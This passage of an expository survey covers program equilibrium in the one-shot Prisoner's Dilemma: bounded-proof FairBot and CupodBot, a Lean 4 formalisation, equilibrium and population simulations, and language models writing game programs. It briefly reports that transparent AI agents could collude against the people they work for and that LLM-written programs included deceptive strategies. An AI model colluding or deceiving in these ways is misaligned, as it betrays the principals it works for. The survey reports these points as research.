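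The method of levels doesn't show any of this because it doesn't account for proof length. Critch and colleagues have asked for a version of provability logic that tracks it. With such a logic, the software that solves matches between modal agents could also report how large each program's proof-search limit has to be.

### FairBot_k against CupodBot_k

The outcome of the match between FairBot_k and CupodBot_k also seems to depend on certificates. Each program searches for a proof that the other makes its default move, and each makes its own default move only if its search fails.

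Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that FairBot_k plays D and CupodBot_k plays C for large k, but they couldn't prove it. They rejected a symmetry argument in which the two programs make opposite moves because they are mirror images, and FairBot_k is the one that defects because it can't be exploited. Their reason was that swapping C and D in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker that both programs use. If C stands for 0 and D for 1, for example, a sentence about C might have a shorter proof than the corresponding sentence about D, because PA's axioms treat 0 and 1 differently.

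Duclaux and colleagues avoid the problem by building the symmetry into the proof system. Their two move symbols are interchangeable, so swapping them turns any proof into another correct proof. The swapped proof has exactly the same length because they count every symbol as one and state the axiom about the two symbols in both orders, so that swapping adds no extra step.

Swapping the move symbols in a sentence changes the moves but not the programs it refers to, so references to programs need special care. Suppose FairBot_k has the Gödel number 500 and CupodBot_k has the number 700. The swap turns "program 700 plays C against program 500" into "program 700 plays D against program 500".

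Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to both programs by the smaller number, plus an instruction that contains the move symbols. FairBot_k becomes "program 500 with its moves in the order C, D", and CupodBot_k becomes "program 500 with its moves in the order D, C". Swapping C and D now turns a reference to either program into a reference to the other.

With this notation, the argument is short:

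1. FairBot_k searches for a proof of "CupodBot_k plays C against FairBot_k".
2. CupodBot_k searches for a proof of "FairBot_k plays D against CupodBot_k".
3. Swapping the symbols turns each of these sentences into the other. So either both have a proof of at most k symbols or neither does.
4. If both did, FairBot_k would play C and CupodBot_k would play D, and both sentences would be false. A sound system can't prove them.
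5. Both searches therefore fail, and each program makes its default move. FairBot_k plays D and CupodBot_k plays C, as in the unlimited case.

Unlike FairBot_k's cooperation with its own copy, this result holds for every k, because the argument doesn't require any proof to fit within the limit. It also doesn't depend on the bounded consistency problem. CupodBot_k cooperates, but FairBot_k fails to find a proof of this, so we know that the certificate is too long in this match.

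The proof applies only to systems with this symmetry. In another sound system, FairBot_k still can't play C while CupodBot_k plays D, so the only alternatives are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. For both to cooperate, FairBot_k would have to prove within k symbols that CupodBot_k's search fails. For both to defect, CupodBot_k would have to prove the same about FairBot_k's search. Either proof would show that the system can prove Con(n), for n close to k, in about k symbols.

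## Machine-checked outcomes and simulated populations

Proofs about programs with a limited search are long, and mistakes in them are easy to miss. Duclaux and colleagues found one in the 2022 paper by Critch and colleagues. It concerns DIMCID, a program that plays D if it finds a proof of "if this program plays C, then the opponent plays D", and otherwise plays C. DIMCID with a large enough search limit defects against every opponent, but the 2022 paper gave its cooperation with CooperateBot as an example.

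DIMCID plays D whatever the opponent does. Let P be "DIMCID plays D" and Q be "the opponent plays D". DIMCID tries to prove "if not P, then Q", which means the same as "P or Q". Adding one line to a proof of P gives a proof of "P or Q", so if P is provable, DIMCID plays D. This is □P → P, and P follows by Löb's theorem.

To guard against such errors, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean 4, the proof assistant that Berns used for modal agents. Unlike Berns's library, theirs covers proof lengths and program runs. They know of no earlier formalisation of programs with a limited search.

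### What Lean checks

The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months to write. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, while software agents built on Anthropic's Claude language models wrote most of the lines. Lean's kernel checks every step regardless of who wrote it, so using agents doesn't make the proofs less reliable.

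Lean lets users leave gaps in proofs by writing "sorry", and it lets them add their own axioms. The code contains no such gaps and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

| Part of the code | Lines |
|---|---|
| The proof system, the programs and Löb's theorem for limited searches | 23,000 |
| Proof that the system can check its own proofs at a polynomial cost | 96,000 |
| Outcomes of the matches | 20,000 |
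| Programs that know only part of their opponent's code | 14,000 |
| Reading guide and audit | 6,000 |

About 60% of the lines prove a bound on E(ℓ), the work needed to check a proof of ℓ symbols inside the system. Until that proof was complete, the Lean theorem that two FairBots cooperate had the bound as an assumption.

Lean doesn't run the programs' searches, which are finite but, according to Duclaux and colleagues, computationally impractical. Their definition of a run treats a search as successful if a proof of at most k symbols exists, and they then prove that one does or doesn't. Each theorem applies to specific values of k. For example, FairBot defects against CupodBot at every k, while two FairBots cooperate at every k above some threshold. Lean confirms this cooperation, but nobody has observed it or knows the threshold.

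### What readers still have to trust

The kernel checks that the theorems follow from the definitions, but not that the definitions capture what people mean by "program", "proof" or "plays C". Of the ten definitions that matter here, three specify the theory, the length of a proof and the limited box □_k, six specify how to represent programs and the sentences they search for, and one specifies what a program plays. Readers also have to trust the definitions in Foundation, a Lean library for mathematical logic.

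In this system a proof is a tree with a set of formulas at each node, and its length is the total number of symbols across all nodes. A formula that stays in place for ten steps therefore counts ten times. This is a legitimate measure, but a threshold for k under it wouldn't apply to a FairBot that counts the symbols of a proof written as a plain list.

### FairBot against eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues give each player 2 for (C,C) and 0 for (D,D). If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. The eight programs in their basic library are CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot (under the name DupocBot), CupodBot, and four that simulate their opponent against fixed programs. The table gives FairBot's results for large k.

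| Opponent | How the opponent decides | FairBot plays | Opponent plays | FairBot's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always C | C | C | 2 |
| DefectBot | Always D | D | D | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | Copies FairBot's move against CooperateBot | C | C | 2 |
| DBot | Does the opposite of FairBot's move against DefectBot | D* | C | 3* |
| OBot | C only if FairBot plays C against both CooperateBot and DefectBot | D | D | 0 |
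| EBot | D if FairBot plays C against DefectBot; otherwise C if FairBot plays C against CooperateBot or MirrorBot (the same program as MimicBot) | D* | C | 3* |
| FairBot | C if it finds a proof that its opponent plays C | C | C | 2 |
| CupodBot | D if it finds a proof that its opponent plays D | D | C | 3 |

The entries with an asterisk depend on the bounded consistency problem, the open question of how long a proof must be to show that a search fails. DBot and EBot cooperate because FairBot's search against DefectBot fails, and FairBot cooperates in return only if it can prove this failure within its own limit. TitForTatBot avoids this problem because it cooperates when FairBot's search against CooperateBot succeeds, and that success has a short proof.

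If the proofs of failure fit within the limit, both marked matches end in (C,C). FairBot then gets 2 points instead of 3 in each, so being able to prove more lowers its score.

The full set of twelve programs has 78 pairings, counting each program against itself. Theorems in Lean give a definite outcome for 69 of them. For the other nine, they give the outcome under each possible answer to the open questions.

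### Equilibria among the eight programs

Suppose each player chooses one of the eight programs, possibly at random. An equilibrium is then a pair of probability distributions, one for each player, in which neither player can gain by changing their own. Duclaux and colleagues calculated all the equilibria in exact fractions, assuming that the proofs of failure are too long. There are infinitely many, but all of them are averages of 21 extreme equilibria, which fall into three groups.

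| Group | Extreme equilibria | What each player may choose | Average points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | FairBot; or 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 FairBot; or 2/3 TitForTatBot and 1/3 FairBot; or 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 FairBot | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot and 1/6 EBot | 3/2 |
| Full defection | 4 | DefectBot; or 2/3 DefectBot and 1/3 OBot | 0 |

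The first group has 16 members because each player can use any of the four strategies. In the second group, both players cooperate with probability 11/18.

FairBot has a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and no other program appears in all of them. We can derive the 1/9 from the payoffs. Let c, t and f be the probabilities of CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and FairBot. All three cooperate with one another, so each gets 2 points. A player who switches to DefectBot gets 3 points against CooperateBot and 0 against the others. A player who switches to OBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against FairBot. Neither switch may pay, so

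3c ≤ 2

2c + 3t ≤ 2.

The second condition gives c + t ≤ 2/3 + c/3. Since c is at most 2/3, c + t is at most 8/9, so FairBot's share is at least 1/9. A small share of FairBots can therefore protect a large share of programs that defectors could otherwise exploit.

### Simulated populations

An equilibrium may exist without players ever reaching it. Duclaux and colleagues therefore simulated large populations of programs that meet at random. A program's share of the population changes at the rate

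share × (the program's average points − the population's average points),

so programs that do better than average spread. Biologists and economists call this model replicator dynamics.

The simulation began with 1,000 random populations, drawn so that every possible mixture of the eight programs was equally likely. All 1,000 reached full cooperation. FairBot has an advantage in payoffs at the start of a typical run. If all eight programs have equal shares, FairBot averages 15/8 points, more than any other program, while TitForTatBot averages 13/8 and DefectBot 6/8.

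FairBot survived in every run. In 955 runs it ended up alongside both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, and it was the only survivor in just 8. Its final share ranged from about 15% to 100%. Once the defectors have disappeared, the three cooperators all get 2 points per match, so none of them displaces the others.

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulation with other libraries and with the opposite answer to the open problem.

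| Library | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| Seven programs, without CupodBot | 100% |
| Eight programs | 100% |
| Ten programs, adding CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot | 97.5% |
| Twelve programs, also adding CIMCIC and DIMDID | 100% |
| Eight programs, if the proofs of failure fit within the limit | 95.9% |

DupocTrollBot cooperates with every program except FairBot. DefectBot gets 3 points against it and FairBot gets 0, so FairBot can become very rare before the other programs die out. It then recovers slowly, because among DefectBots a FairBot scores only when it meets another FairBot. If FairBot's share is f, it averages 2f points and the population averages 2f², so f grows at the rate 2f²(1 − f). Starting from a very small f, FairBot needs about 1/(2f) units of time to become common, which is 500 million units for a share of one in a billion. The simulation stopped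 after a billion units, when 23 of the 1,000 populations were still defecting.

In the twelve-program library, CIMCIC solves this problem. It makes the same moves as FairBot against all eight basic programs, but DupocTrollBot doesn't defect against it.

The last row of the table assumes FairBot can prove that its search against DefectBot fails. FairBot then cooperates with DBot and EBot instead of exploiting them. With equal shares, it averages 13/8 points, no more than TitForTatBot. Of the 1,000 populations, 41 were still defecting at the end. Two more partially cooperative equilibria appear, but no population reached them.

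Duclaux and colleagues describe the fully cooperative group as unchanged in this case, which doesn't quite fit their own outcomes. Against 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 FairBot, a player who switches to EBot would now get 3 points from CooperateBot and 2 from FairBot. That averages 8/3, more than 2, so the mix of CooperateBot and FairBot is no longer part of an equilibrium. The other three strategies remain, including the one that plays FairBot with probability 1/9.

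### How much depends on the choice of programs

The percentages describe these programs and starting populations chosen uniformly, so they don't estimate how often cooperation would arise among programs that people actually write. Adding just two programs stopped some populations from reaching cooperation within the simulated time. Duclaux and colleagues nevertheless argue that a much larger library is unnecessary, because adding programs that always do worse than some other program doesn't change the equilibria.

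FairBot's special role also depends on the library. Two CIMCICs cooperate and no program can exploit them, so in the twelve-program library they form a fully cooperative equilibrium without FairBot. Two copies of ExactCopy would do the same if the library included it.

The model's payoffs also don't account for computation. DefectBot returns its move at once, whereas FairBot may have to search through an enormous number of texts. Even a small penalty for each text searched would make FairBot a poor choice.

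### From programs to real agents

Barasz and colleagues asked in 2014 whether their theorems imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They answered "no, not yet", because real agents have no perfectly reliable way to exchange source code and because even programs with a limited search might need impossibly long computations. The results of 2026 don't remove either obstacle. Checking the theorems in Lean makes them more certain but doesn't shorten the searches.

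Barasz and colleagues also warned against applying the results to people, because the way people read each other's psychology only slightly resembles reading source code. They thought governments and corporations might be a closer match, but didn't consider that application straightforward either. In their view, the theorems show that a better approach to such decisions is possible but don't show that it is practical.

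Levine is more optimistic about software. People can only partly read each other's intentions from voices and faces, and they use contracts, treaties and audits to make promises credible. Programs can be completely transparent to one another, so he considers these games a natural model for AI agents that do business together. He adds that the same transparency could help these agents collude against the people they work for.

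### A dispute about "knowing"

In an online discussion of FairBot, one critic accepted the mathematics but denied that it bears on real choices. The critic compared two players. Alice says she will cooperate if she knows you will cooperate, and otherwise defect. Bob says he will defect if he knows you will defect, and otherwise cooperate. The critic would rather play against Bob, and thought two people like Bob would be more likely to cooperate than two like Alice. If we replace knowledge with proof, Alice becomes FairBot and Bob becomes CupodBot, and the theorems show that two FairBots cooperate while two CupodBots defect.

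Another participant replied that the critic had misunderstood the mathematics and that cooperation through Löb's theorem points to a deep principle that the critic's other examples lack.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Preferring Bob as an opponent is consistent with the theorems, because CupodBot never exploits anyone and FairBot gets 3 points against it. The critic's guess about pairs is also correct for programs whose search is too short, since two such FairBots defect and two such CupodBots cooperate. People seldom have anything like a proof of what another person will do, so they probably resemble these programs more than those with a long search. The critic is therefore right that a stated policy of cooperating with known cooperators doesn't make two people cooperate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns agents that can carry out the required proof.

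### Learning without proofs

Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, whose behavior depends on millions of numerical parameters instead of readable instructions. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a much simpler version of this situation that involves no proofs. Each player chooses a number θ and plays C with a probability that increases with

own θ + γ × opponent's θ,

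where γ measures how strongly a player responds to the other's number. The players then repeatedly adjust their numbers in whichever direction raises their own payoff.

If both numbers start near 0, a player who raises θ slightly becomes more likely to cooperate, and the opponent's probability of cooperating rises by γ times as much. With the payoffs used for FairBot in the first section, a player loses 1 point by playing C and gains 2 when the opponent plays C. Raising θ therefore increases the player's expected payoff if 2γ is greater than 1, so learning moves toward cooperation when γ is above 1/2 and toward defection when it is below.

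Todorov and colleagues also let the players learn how strongly to respond to each other, using a small neural network. Players that started with a strong response came to cooperate, but those that started with none didn't reliably do so. The model still assumes perfect transparency, because each player has full access to the other's parameters.

### Language models that write the programs

Language models can also avoid the proof search, by reading a program and estimating what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well leading models predict and classify programs' strategies. They also had models write programs that played, in pairs and in evolving populations, games in which players can see each other's code. Over repeated games, the models adapted their programs to one another. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative,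 some maximised their own payoff, and others were deceptive.

Lin and colleagues developed a similar idea independently and credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with publishing it first. In their method, a language model receives the opponent's code, writes a program in response, and revises it using the game score and the results of tests that check whether the code runs correctly. The players take turns, each responding to the other's latest version. Lin and colleagues report that the method solves several simple coordination games and Level-Based Foraging, a cooperative task on a grid.

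They describe the language model as an approximate interpreter of the opponent's code. The approach can be used on programs for which no proof search could finish, but it gives up FairBot's guarantee against exploitation. A language model can misread a program, and the deceptive strategies that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner observed suggest that other models may write programs that exploit such errors.
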